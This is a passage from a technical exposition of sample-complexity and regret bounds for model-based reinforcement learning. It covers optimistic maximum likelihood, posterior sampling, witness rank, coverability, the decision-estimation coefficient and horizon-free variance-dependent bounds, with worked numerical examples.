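The theory cannot cover problems in which the observations carry no useful information. For example, a lock may have 20 binary digits and two hidden states, "correct so far" and "already wrong". If a light shows the state, each failed attempt reveals the first wrong digit, so the learner opens the lock within 21 attempts. Without the light, it has to search the 2^20 combinations, which takes about half a million attempts on average. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order 2^H for such problems, even when the numbers of observations, actions and selected futures are all constant. Observability is measured by α, the smallest ratio between the L1 distance of two observation distributions and the L1 distance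 of the hidden-state distributions that produce them. A faint light that shows the true state 60% of the time makes the lock observable with α = 0.2. Any guarantee has to get worse as α approaches zero.

### A table with ten states

Suppose the robot takes 20 steps per episode instead of eight, so that S = 10, A = 4 and H = 20, and we want a policy within ε = 0.1 of optimal. With its constant and other logarithms set to 1, the typical theorem requires H² · d · log N / ε² episodes.

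| Factor | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| H² | 400 | horizon: the simulation lemma adds up errors over H steps |
| d = SA | 40 | decoupling: each state-action pair can bring a separate surprise |
| log N = S²A | 400 | class size: one parameter per table entry |
| 1/ε² | 100 | accuracy |

The product is 640 million episodes, which would take about 20 years at one episode per second. The minimax rate that Steier cites, SAH/ε² with the total reward scaled to 1, gives 80,000 episodes, or 22 hours.

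The ratio between the two is 8,000, the product of three factors. The general proof lets any row of the table use the entire likelihood budget of 2β, although all 40 rows share it, which contributes a factor of 40. Total variation controls the error for every possible value function at once, which contributes a factor of S = 10. The remaining factor of 20 is one power of H, which a variance-based analysis can remove.

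The explicit bound proved above has one power of H fewer, which alone would reduce the 640 million episodes to 32 million. But its constant multiplies the bound by 16, and brackets fine enough for that much data raise log N from 400 to about 22,600. With δ = 0.01, the proved bound is 29 billion episodes, though OMLE itself may need far fewer.

Liu and colleagues leave the power of H unspecified, but for tabular models their sharper theorem has the same factor d log N, with d = SA. Their general theorem also covers hidden states, but its regret bound has a factor of d instead of √d, which would require 40 times as many episodes.

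### Earlier and later versions of the bound

The product of a class-size term and a decoupling term goes back to 2014, when Ian Osband and Benjamin Van Roy published *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*. Up to logarithms and problem-dependent constants, their regret bound over T time steps is

√(d_K · d_E · T).

Here d_E is the eluder dimension and d_K is the Kolmogorov dimension, the rate at which the log covering number grows with log(1/α) as the tolerance α shrinks. For the ten-state table, d_K is at most about 400, the class-size factor in the calculation above, and d_E is at most 40, the decoupling factor.

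Their algorithm, posterior sampling, needs no version space. It starts from a prior distribution over environments, draws one model from the posterior before each episode and plays the policy that is best in that model. Given the data so far, the sampled model and the true one have the same distribution, so the policy's value in the sampled model equals V* on average. This equality replaces the optimism step, but the resulting bound holds only on average over environments drawn from the prior, whereas the bound for OMLE holds for every P* in the class.

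The paper measures a model's error by the distance between its mean next state and the true mean, and assumes that future value changes at a limited rate with that mean. Its confidence sets use least squares instead of likelihood and appear only in the proof, so a loose constant in the analysis weakens the theorem but does not change the algorithm's behaviour. By contrast, OMLE with too large a β keeps models that the data have already made implausible. For this reason, Osband and Van Roy expected posterior sampling to be more data-efficient than an optimistic variant.

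Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends OMLE to a learner facing an opponent who adapts to its last m policies. The opponent takes m − 1 episodes to settle after each change of policy, so replanning after every episode, as OMLE does, would be wasteful. Arora's algorithm keeps one policy for an epoch of up to 2^e episodes, where e is the epoch's number, and ends the epoch early if the log-likelihood of the chosen model falls too far below the best. Without that test, a single badly informed choice could persist for a constant fraction of all episodes. For fixed problem parameters, the regret grows like √T over T episodes, and a matching lower bound shows that the dependence on T and on the eluder dimension is optimal. The proof assumes that the log-likelihood ratios of trajectories are bounded, which excludes models that give zero probability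 to possible events.

Lumbreras, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for quantum processes with memory*, replace the hidden state with a quantum system that the learner's measurements disturb. They assume that the distribution of measurement outcomes determines the state after the measurement, with a constant κ that limits how much this reconstruction amplifies errors. A direct proof would add a factor of κ to the bound for every remaining step, making it exponential in the horizon. They show that all but one of these factors cancel and obtain regret of order κ²√K, times a polynomial in the other parameters.

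In their application, the learner extracts energy from a sequence of correlated quantum states, and its regret is the energy it wastes because it doesn't know the source. They simulated a simplified version with a classical memory and horizons of 3, 4 and 5 steps. The wasted energy grew much more slowly than √K. This is expected, because the theorem covers the worst case and each simulation used a single fixed environment.

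The guarantees for OMLE concern the value of policies and do not imply that the learner has found the true hidden dynamics. Two POMDPs with different transition probabilities can produce the same distribution over trajectories under every policy, and confusing them then loses no reward. Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which a model with nearly the highest likelihood has nearly correct transition and observation probabilities, up to a relabelling of the hidden states. When there are at least as many observations as hidden states, they require that different mixtures of hidden states give different observation distributions, that no action's transitions map two different mixtures to the same one, and that the data-collecting policy tries every action and keeps revisiting every state. Accurate parameters matter when the process never resets, because most existing methods for that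 setting plan with an explicit model of the hidden state.

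## Other measures of how hard exploration is

The eluder dimension depends only on the model class. It takes into account every sequence of state-action pairs on which the models can keep disagreeing, including sequences that no policy could produce in the real environment. This can make it very large, as it does for a single ReLU neuron. Several other measures also depend on which states the policies reach, or on what a learner could find out by choosing its policies well. Most of them change only the decoupling step of the proof, but using the decision-estimation coefficient also removes optimism from the proof.

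### Witness rank

Take two candidate models P and P′, with best policies π_P and π_P′. To test P′ on data from the other model's policy, Sun and colleagues follow π_P in the real environment until step h, let π_P′ choose the action there, and compare the next-state distribution of P′ with the true one. The average error is the misfit

W_h(P, P′) = E[ TV( P′(· | s_h, a_h), P*(· | s_h, a_h) ) ], with s_h from π_P and a_h from π_P′.

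These numbers form a matrix with one row for each policy that could gather data and one column for each model under test. For the robot, each entry is a sum over the ten cells:

W_h(P, P′) = Σ_s Pr(π_P is in cell s at step h) · (error of P′ in cell s under its own action).

The matrix therefore has rank at most 10, however many models the class contains.

A low rank limits how often a model that fits the earlier policies can have a large misfit on a new one. If the row for the new policy is a linear combination of earlier rows, a model with no misfit on the earlier rows has none on the new one. With sampling noise, the surviving models have a small but possibly nonzero misfit on the earlier rows, so the proof tracks the volume of an ellipsoid that contains the vectors of all surviving models. Each large misfit on a new policy shrinks this volume to at most 3/5 of its previous size, so for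 rank w the number of such misfits per step is at most about w times a logarithm.

The exact definition of witness rank also allows matrices other than W_h. Let B_h(P, P′) be the same average with the TV error replaced by the error in expected future value, E_{s′∼P′} V_P′(s′) − E_{s′∼P*} V_P′(s′), a kind of term that appears in the simulation lemma's identity. The witness rank is the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries lie between κ·B_h and W_h, where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The rank of B_h is the Bellman rank, which appears in the sample-complexity bound for OLIVE, a value-based algorithm. Since B_h meets the condition with κ = 1, the witness rank is never larger than the Bellman rank.

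The algorithm plays the best policy of the most optimistic surviving model and stops if the real return matches the prediction to within ε/2. Otherwise it finds a step at which the model is wrong, collects more episodes with a random action at that step, and discards every model whose estimated misfit is too large. The random action lets one dataset test the preferred actions of all models, at the cost of a factor |A|. Up to logarithms, the algorithm needs

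H³ · w² · |A| · log(|M|/δ) / (κ²ε²)

episodes. For the robot with ε = 0.1, this is about 20 million times the logarithm, which is 80 times what the typical theorem gives with d = 40. The witness rank is useful because of the problems it covers.

**Factored processes.** In the panel of twenty lamps described earlier, each lamp's next state depends on its own state and that of one neighbour. The panel has about a million states, but Sun and colleagues measure misfit by adding up the errors for the individual lamps, with the action chosen at random. Each lamp's error depends only on the four joint states of that lamp and its neighbour, so the misfit is a sum of 80 products and the rank is at most 80. This sum is at least as large as the TV error for the whole panel, so it controls the error in value. Their algorithm learns every factored process in a number of episodes polynomial in the number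 of table entries.

Value-based methods can fail on the same problems. Sun and colleagues call an algorithm model-free if it accesses a state only through the values that a given set of functions assigns to it. In their comparison, this set contains the optimal value functions and policies of all the candidate models. They construct a family of at most 2^H factored environments in which a model-based algorithm needs only polynomially many episodes. Any model-free algorithm that runs for far fewer than 2^H episodes has at least a one-in-three chance, in some environment of the family, of returning a policy whose value is more than 0.5 below optimal.

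Value functions can leave out useful information, as the following lock shows. An agent sets 20 binary digits in turn, and a panel then lights the lamp for each correct digit. The reward is 1 if all the lamps are lit and 0 otherwise. A model-based learner can read the secret combination from the panel after one attempt. But every candidate model gives the panel a value equal to this reward, so a learner that sees only these values learns only whether the attempt succeeded. It has to try the combinations one by one, as in the earlier lock without a light.

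Sun and colleagues show that a richer set of functions can reveal the state and avoid this lower bound. The bound also does not cover value-based methods that assume more than realizability, and the model-based learner relies on the stronger form of realizability.

### Bilinear classes and the generalized eluder coefficient

Simon Du and colleagues used this kind of factorisation to define bilinear classes in 2021. In a bilinear class, each candidate P has two vectors at each step h, X_h(P) and Y_h(P). The amount by which P overestimates the value of its own policy is at most the sum over steps of |⟨Y_h(P) − Y_h(P*), X_h(P)⟩|. The learner must also be able to use data from P's policy to estimate ⟨Y_h(P′) − Y_h(P*), X_h(P)⟩ for every other candidate P′. The elliptical potential lemma then applies to the sequence X_h(P_1), X_h(P_2), …, which has one feature vector per policy instead of one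 per state-action pair.

Bilinear classes include environments in which the optimal value functions V* and Q* are both linear in known features. Linearity of Q* alone is not enough for sample-efficient learning, since *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* gives a lower bound for that case that is exponential in the number of features.

The generalized eluder coefficient, which Han Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes the conclusion of the decoupling step as its definition. It is the smallest d for which, up to lower-order terms,

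Σ_k [ V_{P_k}(π_k) − V(π_k) ] ≤ √( d · Σ_k Σ_{i<k} L_i(P_k) )

for every sequence of models, where L_i(P) is the expected squared error of P on data from episode i. The likelihood bound limits each inner sum to order β, so the regret is of order √(d·β·K). The definition has the same form as the condition that optimistic maximum likelihood uses for whole trajectories, and it also covers many hidden-state problems.

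### Averaging over a posterior

Optimistic maximum likelihood searches the whole version space for the best pair of model and policy. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling*, replace this search with a random draw. Their algorithm, MOPS, starts from a prior p₀ over models. In the setting here, with known rewards and a fixed starting state, the weight of a model P before episode k is proportional to

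p₀(P) · exp( γ(k − 1) · V_P(π_P) ) · (likelihood of the data under P)^(1/6).

The middle factor gives more weight to models that predict a high value, and γ controls how strongly. MOPS draws one model from this distribution, plays that model's best policy up to a random step, and records the transition there. It needs no threshold β. Drawing from the distribution can be hard, but Agarwal and Zhang note that ensembles of models or gradient-based sampling can approximate it.

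The difficulty in the proof is that the sampled model chooses the policy on which its own error counts. The Hellinger decoupling coefficient measures how much this coupling costs. Let z be the state-action pair at step h, and let B(P, z) be the error in expected future value when P predicts the next state. In the most common case, the coefficient is the smallest c for which every distribution p over models satisfies

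E_{P∼p} E_{z∼π_P} [ B(P, z) ] ≤ √( c · E_{P∼p} E_{z∼π} [ 2 Hel²(P, P*; z) ] ),

up to a small additive term. On the left, the same draw of P chooses the policy and undergoes the test. On the right, the data come from the exploration policy π, independently of the model under test, so the likelihood can control the error. (Agarwal and Zhang define squared Hellinger distance without the factor ½, hence the 2.)

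For tables, the inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. Let d_P(z) be the probability that π_P visits z at step h, let d̄(z) be its average over p, and let e_P(z) be the TV error of P at z. Then

E_P Σ_z d_P(z) e_P(z) ≤ √( Σ_z E_P[d_P(z)²] / d̄(z) ) · √( Σ_z d̄(z) E_P[e_P(z)²] ).

The second factor is the error of an independently drawn model on data from the average policy. Since d_P(z)² is at most d_P(z), each term of the sum in the first factor is at most 1. The coefficient is therefore at most the number of state-action pairs, which is 40 for the robot.

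The rest of the proof trades three quantities against each other. The inequality √(cx) ≤ μx + c/(4μ) turns each square root into a multiple of the squared error plus a constant. Agarwal and Zhang show that the sampled models' squared errors and their lack of optimism together cost at most log|M|/γ + 2γK over K episodes, with a uniform prior over a finite class. If sampled policies also gather the data, the expected regret is at most

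log|M|/γ + 2γK + 5H²cγK.

For large K, the best γ makes this about 4.5 · H√(c·K·log|M|). For a general prior, log(1/p) replaces log|M|, where p is the prior probability near the true model. If a prior over a million models gives the true one a probability of 1/100, the logarithmic term falls from 13.8 to 4.6.

When the witness rank is w and the number of actions is finite, MOPS needs about H²·w·|A|·log|M|/(κ²ε²) episodes. The algorithm of Sun and colleagues needs H·w times as many. For the robot, MOPS removes the entire factor of 80.

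MOPS also covers the kernelized nonlinear regulator, a continuous control model in which the next state is Wφ(s, a) plus Gaussian noise, with known features φ and an unknown matrix W. With d_φ features, d_s state coordinates and noise of standard deviation σ, the average loss per episode is of order H√(d_φ²·d_s/(σ²K)), up to logarithmic factors. An earlier analysis specific to this model has d_φ(d_s + d_φ) in place of d_φ²·d_s, which for 20 features and 6 coordinates means 520 instead of 2,400. The MOPS result rests on a condition more general than this model, and Agarwal and Zhang consider it unclear how to express that condition through bilinear classes or the decision-estimation coefficient.

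The guarantee is weaker for some problems with infinitely many actions, where a uniformly random action is no longer useful. For these problems, MOPS draws two models, follows the best policy of one until step h, and uses the other to choose the action at step h. An extra application of Cauchy–Schwarz makes the bound on the number of episodes grow like 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerance ε multiplies the bound by 16.

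### Coverability

Counting all state-action pairs in the proof for tables is often wasteful. Since d_P(z)² is also at most d_P(z) times the largest probability with which any policy visits z, the sum in the first factor is at most Σ_z max_π d_π(z). Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, call the largest value of this sum over the steps h cumulative reachability, and prove that it equals another quantity, coverability:

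C = min_μ max_{π,h,z} d_π,h(z) / μ_h(z).

Here μ_h is any distribution over state-action pairs at step h. No policy visits any pair z more than C times as often as μ_h does, that is, d_π,h(z) ≤ C·μ_h(z), so a small C means that one distribution covers every policy. Taking the maximum over policies and summing over z shows that the cumulative reachability is at most C. Conversely, choosing μ_h proportional to max_π d_π,h(z) makes the largest ratio d_π,h(z)/μ_h(z) equal to the cumulative reachability.

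For the robot, C is 39.9. By step 8 it can be in any chosen cell with probability at least 0.974, so the policies hardly overlap and coverability helps very little. Adding twenty flickering on/off lights above the floor to the state creates about 42 million state-action pairs, but C stays at 39.9. Given the whole sequence of flickers, a policy that reacts to the lights is an ordinary policy on the floor, so it cannot reach a cell with more than the maximum probability, and this remains true after averaging over the flickers. Xie and colleagues prove that neither uncontrollable noise of this kind nor replacing each state with a camera image that identifies it increases C. The Bellman rank can be arbitrarily large for problems that combine both.

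**The summation argument.** The bound on the decoupling coefficient gives MOPS a regret of order H√(C·K·log|M|). An optimistic learner that picks one model per episode needs a different argument. Xie and colleagues developed one for value functions that also works for models. For a fixed step h, let d_k(z) be the visitation probability of π_k, D_k(z) the sum of d_i(z) over earlier episodes, and e_k(z) the TV error of P_k. After a concentration step, the likelihood bound limits Σ_z D_k(z) e_k(z)² to order β.

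The proof splits the episodes for each pair z at the point where D_k(z) reaches C·μ(z). Before that point, the errors at z contribute at most 2C·μ(z), because e_k is at most 1, and summing over z gives 2C. After it, Cauchy–Schwarz gives

Σ_k Σ_z d_k(z) e_k(z) ≤ √( Σ_k Σ_z d_k(z)² / D_k(z) ) · √( Σ_k Σ_z D_k(z) e_k(z)² ).

The second factor is of order √(βK). In the first factor, D_k(z) is at least half of D_k(z) + C·μ(z), and one of the two copies of d_k(z) is at most max_π d_π(z). This leaves, for each z, the sum over k of d_k(z)/(D_k(z) + C·μ(z)), which is at most 2 log(1 + K) because it behaves like the sum of 1/k. The sum over z of max_π d_π(z) is at most C, so the first factor is of order √(C·log K). Summing over the H steps gives a regret of order H√(C·β·K·log K). The learner doesn't need to know μ, which appears only in the proof.

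The argument requires a bound on squared errors, which cannot cancel each other, and the assumptions needed to obtain that bound depend on the kind of learner:

- For a model-based learner, realizability is enough, because the likelihood bound controls squared errors directly.
- For a value-based learner, Xie and colleagues assume Bellman completeness as well. They leave open whether coverability and a class containing Q* would suffice. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) still pairs coverability with completeness.
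- For a learner that has only a class of policies, coverability is not enough. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* constructs problems with constant coverability in which finding the best policy in the class takes exponentially many samples in the horizon, even for learners that can reset the environment to an earlier state.

The distribution μ also has to cover all policies. Xie and colleagues show that a distribution covering only the optimal policy, which can be enough for learning from a fixed dataset, does not make exploration efficient.

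Coverability does not depend on the model class, so it can greatly overstate how hard exploration is. The slip class has eluder dimension 1 on any floor, but coverability can be close to four million on a floor with a million cells if the robot has time to reach every cell.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

Optimistic learners and posterior sampling can explore inefficiently because they only try policies that are optimal in some candidate model. Suppose the tree with 4^20 lists of choices and one hidden prize also has a sign that shows the list leading to the prize to any agent that gives up the prize for one episode. Reading the sign once would solve the problem, but doing so is not optimal in any candidate model. Neither method ever reads it, so both search the tree for hundreds of billions of episodes.

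*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* measures instead the best available trade-off between regret and information. Let P(π) be the distribution over trajectories that policy π produces under model P, let P̄ be a reference model, which acts as the learner's current guess, and let D² = 2Hel². The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) is

dec_γ(P̄) = min_p max_{P∈M} E_{π∼p} [ V_P(π_P) − V_P(π) − γ · D²( P(π), P̄(π) ) ].

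The learner chooses a distribution p over policies, and an adversary then chooses the true model. The adversary's payoff is the learner's regret minus γ times the evidence that the policy provides against the guess. A small DEC means that whenever the guess is badly wrong, the learner either has low regret or gets strong evidence against the guess. In the tree example, reading the sign with probability of order 1/γ is enough to make the DEC of order 1/γ.

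**The upper bound.** The algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions, forms an estimate P̂_k of the model before each episode and plays the distribution that attains the minimum for P̄ = P̂_k. The true model is one of the adversary's options, so the expected regret in episode k is at most dec_γ(P̂_k) plus γ times the squared error of P̂_k under the policy played. Summing over the episodes gives

Regret(K) ≤ K · max dec_γ + γ · (total squared estimation error).

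If P̂_k is a Bayesian mixture of the models in a finite class, the total error is at most log|M| in expectation. For many problems the DEC is at most d/γ for some dimension d, and choosing the best γ then gives a regret bound of 2√(d·K·log|M|). For an infinite class, under a mild condition on densities, the minimum of log N(ε) + ε²K over ε replaces log|M|, up to logarithms. Here N(ε) is the class's covering number at tolerance ε in Hellinger distance over trajectories.

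The choice of reference model affects both the DEC and the estimation error. Consider the tree without the sign. If the guess is a single candidate, the DEC is zero for γ ≥ ½, because playing the guessed route either wins the prize or shows that the guess is wrong. But such guesses can be wrong in hundreds of billions of episodes, so the estimation error is huge. If the guess is a mixture of all candidates, the estimation error is at most 27.7, but the DEC stays near 1 until γ approaches the number of lists. In *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, Chen, Mei and Bai (2022) use a distribution over candidates as the reference, average the distance over it, and update it with the likelihood raised to the power 1/3. Like the square root in the likelihood proof, a power of at most ½ controls the errors of the individual models, whereas the full likelihood controls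 only the mixture's error. Their algorithm's regret is at most K·dec_γ + 10γ·log(|M|/δ). They also show that optimistic maximum likelihood and MOPS have similar bounds under similar conditions.

**The lower bound.** The DEC also limits what any algorithm can achieve. Up to logarithmic factors, for every algorithm there is a model in the class on which the regret is at least of order

max_γ min{ K · dec_γ, γ },

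with moderate probability. This version of the DEC includes only models whose optimal value is not much higher than the reference model's. The proof runs the algorithm in the reference model and looks at the policies it plays on average. By the definition of the DEC, some alternative model makes these policies costly while producing nearly the same data. Unless the algorithm pays about γ in regret to tell the two apart, it behaves the same way in the alternative and suffers there.

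If the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) is of order d/γ, the lower bound on regret is of order √(dK). For tabular MDPs whose transition rule may change from step to step, the bound is of order √(H|S||A|K), which matches the minimax rate. None of the earlier measures has a lower bound that holds for arbitrary classes.

Qualitatively, a small DEC is also necessary for learning. For a convex class with moderate estimation error, some algorithm has regret below K^p for some p < 1 if and only if the DEC shrinks polynomially in 1/γ. A 2023 follow-up by Foster and colleagues removes the convexity condition.

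The upper bound contains an estimation term, log|M|, that the lower bound lacks. For the robot's tables, log|M| is at least several hundred, and the two bounds on the number of episodes differ by that factor. Neither bound is always tight. In a bandit, a one-step problem with A actions and no states, the true rate is √(AK), which matches the lower bound. When the reward is linear in d features over the unit ball, the true rate is d√K, but the lower bound gives only √(dK), so the estimation term is needed. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* concludes that determining the true rate in general requires additional complexity parameters.

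One variant of the bound replaces log|M| with the logarithm of the number of policies that are optimal in some model. For the robot, this is at most log 4^80, or about 111. But the DEC in this variant is taken over all mixtures of models, and in Markov decision processes it can be so large that the bound is useless.

The 2023 work also replaces the penalty γD² with a hard limit on the expected squared distance. With this constraint, the DEC parts of the upper and lower bounds match, and the lower bounds hold for expected regret, but the log|M| gap remains. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) proves lower bounds that depend explicitly on the failure probability δ, so they apply to guarantees at a chosen confidence level.

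Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, reduce the estimation term by estimating only value functions, so the bound depends on the size of the value class instead of log|M|. An earlier method of this kind relied on optimism and had regret of order K^(3/4). Their method explores purely to gain information and has regret of order K^(2/3), or √K under Bellman completeness. It also allows rewards to change adversarially between episodes, provided they are linear in known features. They regard the exact trade-off between estimating a model and making decisions as largely unsolved.

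The table gives regret rates up to constants and logarithms in K and δ, except for witness rank, where it gives the number of episodes. The total reward lies in [0, 1] and the class is finite.

| Measure | Definition in a phrase | Rate | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness rank w | Rank of the matrix of model errors, indexed by policies and models | H³w²·\|A\|·log\|M\|/(κ²ε²) episodes; H²w·\|A\|·log\|M\|/(κ²ε²) with MOPS | Requires finitely many actions |
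| Generalized eluder coefficient d | Ratio between squared total error on new policies and accumulated squared error on past data | √(d·K·log\|M\|), times a power of H | Each problem needs its own proof that d is small |
| Decoupling coefficient c | Cost of testing a sampled model on its own policy | H√(c·K·log\|M\|) | 1/ε⁴ episodes for some problems with infinitely many actions |
| Coverability C | Largest ratio between any policy's visits and the best covering distribution | H√(C·K·log\|M\|) | Can be huge for easy classes; unknown whether realizability of Q* suffices for value-based learners |
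| DEC, when of order d/γ | Best trade-off between regret and information | Between √(dK) and √(d·K·log\|M\|) | Correct dependence on log\|M\|; a hard min–max problem in every episode |

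## Bounds that depend on variance instead of the horizon

Replacing the eluder dimension with another measure changes the factor d in the regret bound, but many of the resulting bounds keep a power of H. This power of H comes from the simulation lemma, in which a total-variation (TV) error at any step can lose the whole reward of the episode. Wang and colleagues remove it, up to logarithms, by changing only the analysis of the optimistic maximum-likelihood learner described earlier.

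### Where the total-variation bound is wasteful

Each term of the identity behind the simulation lemma compares the average of the model's value function V_{h+1,P}(s′) under P with its average under P*. The TV bound allows this function to swing between 0 and 1 at every step. But the total reward of an episode is at most 1, so the outcome can't depend heavily on every step. The law of total variance makes this precise. If the policy is deterministic and V_{h+1} is its true value function, then

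Σ_h E_{π,P*} [ Var_{s′∼P*}( V_{h+1}(s′) ) ] = Var(total reward).

The right side is at most 1/4, however long the episode is.

On the direct route, the robot's total reward is 1 with probability 0.974 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.025. The chance of arriving in time is 0.098 higher if the first attempt to move succeeds than if it fails, so that attempt contributes 0.09 · 0.098², or 0.0009, to the sum. If every attempt decided the whole outcome, each would contribute 0.09, and the robot's average of 5.52 attempts would contribute 0.50, twenty times the true total.

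Let e_h be the Hellinger distance between the model and the truth at step h, and let v_h be the variance of the next value. The TV bound gives a value error of order Σ_h e_h, which can be as large as √H · √(Σ_h e_h²). If the error at each step were only of order √v_h · e_h, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality would give √(Σ_h v_h) · √(Σ_h e_h²), and the first factor would be at most 1/2 instead of √H.

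### The mean-difference lemma

Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024), in *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, proved a lemma that supplies the missing factor √v_h. It uses the triangular discrimination between two distributions f and g,

D(f, g) = Σ_x (f(x) − g(x))² / (f(x) + g(x)),

which always lies between 2 Hel² and 4 Hel², so the likelihood bound controls it too. For distributions on [0, 1], the lemma states that

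|E_f[x] − E_g[x]| ≤ 4√( Var_f · D(f, g) ) + 5 D(f, g).

A short argument gives a bound of the same form with smaller constants. Let c be the mean of f. Subtracting c from x does not change the difference in means, so by Cauchy–Schwarz the difference is at most √(D(E_f[(x − c)²] + E_g[(x − c)²])). The first expectation is Var_f, and the second is at most 3Var_f + D by another application of Cauchy–Schwarz. The difference is therefore at most √(D(4Var_f + D)), which is at most 2√(Var_f · D) + D.

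Suppose the robot's future value is 1 if its next move succeeds and 0 if it slips, and the data guarantee only that the model's squared Hellinger distance from the truth is at most 0.001. The table shows how far off the model's predicted value can be.

| True slip probability | Variance of the next value | Largest error in value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.011 |
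| 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

The inequality TV ≤ √2 · Hel gives 0.045 in every row, which is exact for a fair coin but more than twenty times too large for a robot that never slips. With its published constants, the lemma gives 0.010 in the last row but 0.146 in the first, which is worse than the TV bound. For noisy steps, the lemma helps only when the errors of many steps add up.

The proof applies the lemma to the distribution of the next value V_{h+1,P}(s′) rather than the distribution of the next state s′. Merging states of equal value cannot increase the Hellinger distance. If lights above the floor flicker at random without affecting the value, they add variance to the next state but not to the next value.

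### The regret bound and its special cases

Let Var_k be the variance of the total reward under π_k, and let d be the ℓ₁ eluder dimension of the squared Hellinger distances at scale 1/(KH). For a finite class and β = 4 log(K|M|/δ), Wang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret(K) ≤ C · [ √( d · L · Σ_k Var_k ) + d · L ], where L = log(KH|M|/δ) · log(KH).

For an infinite class, the bracketing number replaces |M|. The horizon appears only inside logarithms, so the bound is nearly horizon-free. It is also second-order, because the variances of the returns replace the number of episodes K. The learner does not need to know or estimate these variances.

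A first-order bound, which depends on the optimal value V*, follows directly. For a reward between 0 and 1, the variance is at most the mean, and the mean under π_k is at most V*, so the variances sum to at most K·V*. Suppose the best policy succeeds in only 1% of episodes and we want a policy whose success rate is within ε = 0.001 of that. Up to constants, the leading term requires 10,000 · d · L episodes, while a bound proportional to √K without the V* factor requires 1,000,000 · d · L. Wang and colleagues note that first-order bounds are usually more natural for costs, where a small optimal value means that the best policy is nearly perfect, and expect their results to carry over to that setting.

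If the true transitions are deterministic, every Var_k is zero and the regret is at most of order d · L, which grows only logarithmically with K. Halving the tolerance then roughly doubles the number of episodes needed, instead of quadrupling it. The class may still contain random models, and the algorithm doesn't need to be told that the truth is deterministic. Learning is faster because nearby wrong models are ruled out sooner. In the slip class with β = 18.4 as before, if the robot never slips, the model with success probability 0.99 loses 0.01 in log-likelihood per move and typically leaves the version space after about 1,800 moves. If moves succeed half the time, the model with success probability 0.51 loses only 0.0002 per move and stays in the version space for about 92,000 moves.

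With the values of d and log N for tables of transition probabilities, the regret bound becomes

|S|^1.5 · |A| · √(Σ_k Var_k) + |S|³|A|², up to logarithms.

For the table with ten states, four actions and 20 steps, with ε = 0.1 and constants and logarithms set to 1, this bound requires about 680,000 episodes if every variance is 1/4, while the typical theorem requires 640 million. Even with zero variance, the second term requires 160,000. The omitted logarithms are substantial, since log(KH) alone is about 16.

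### How the proof avoids the horizon

The proof must also keep H out of the decoupling step, where refitting only between episodes added a term dH to the earlier bound. Suppose an episode has a thousand steps and the robot spends all of them pushing against an unfamiliar wall. A wrong table can then be wrong a thousand times before the learner discards it, although the episode costs at most 1 in regret. Wang and colleagues therefore set aside the few episodes in which some model's accumulated error grows more than fourfold, as described earlier. Each of these adds at most 1 to the regret. In the others, the error accumulated by the end of the episode is at most about seven times the likelihood bound, so the bin argument for plain sums limits the total squared Hellinger error to

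E = d · log(K|M|/δ) · log(KH),

up to a constant.

For the remaining episodes, the proof follows the path that the learner actually took. The predicted value V_{P_k}(π_k) minus the reward received is a sum of mean differences along this path plus noise from the random next states. Bernstein's inequality, a concentration bound that uses the variance of the noise instead of its range, limits the noise to order √A, up to logarithms. Here A is the sum, over all visited pairs, of the variance of V_{h+1,P_k}(s′) when s′ comes from P*. The mean-difference lemma and Cauchy–Schwarz limit the mean differences to order

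G = √(A · E) + E.

Let B be the sum A with the learned model's value function replaced by the true value function of π_k. The law of total variance requires the true value function, so it applies to B but not to A, and B is at most of order Σ_k Var_k plus a logarithm. Let Δ_h be the learned value function minus the true one at step h, and let C₀ be the summed variance of Δ_{h+1}(s′). Then A ≤ 2B + 2C₀, so it remains to show that C₀ is small without introducing a factor of H.

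The variance of Δ_{h+1} is E[Δ²_{h+1}] − (E[Δ_{h+1}])². Replacing the first expectation with Δ²_{h+1} at the observed next state, and shifting its index by one step, gives a sum of terms Δ_h² − (E[Δ_{h+1}])². Each term is at most 2|Δ_h − E[Δ_{h+1}]| because Δ lies between −1 and 1. By the Bellman equation, Δ_h − E[Δ_{h+1}] is the mean difference at step h, and G already bounds the sum of these differences.

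Replacing the expectation adds new noise, whose size depends on C₁, the summed variance of Δ². Repeating the argument for C₁ brings in the variance of Δ⁴, and so on. If C_m is the summed variance of Δ raised to the power 2^m, then, up to constants,

C_m ≤ 2^m · G + √( C_{m+1} · log(1/δ) ) + log(1/δ).

The only direct bound on any C_m is KH, which is 20 million for a million episodes of 20 steps. Using it for C₁ would bring back a term of order √(KH), or about 4,500. If it is applied at C₁₀ instead, it affects C₀ only through its 1,024th root, which is about 1.02. With about log₂(KH/G) levels, the recursion gives C₀ ≤ 4G. It follows that A is at most of order B + √(A · E) + E, and solving for A shows that it is at most of order B + E. Substituting this into G yields the theorem.

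### What the theorem requires

These bounds require the transition rule to be the same at every step. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* that if the rule can change, a factor of order √H in the regret is generally unavoidable. The minimax rate of |S||A|H/ε² quoted earlier for tables includes the factor H because it allows the rule to change. For a fixed rule, the lower bound on regret is of order √(|S||A|K), the same as for a contextual bandit, which has only one step. For the ten-state table, this amounts to 4,000 episodes, far below the 680,000 above.

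The theorem also requires realizability and a total reward between 0 and 1 on every possible trajectory. Since the rewards are known, the learner can ignore any pair of policy and model whose predicted value lies outside this range.

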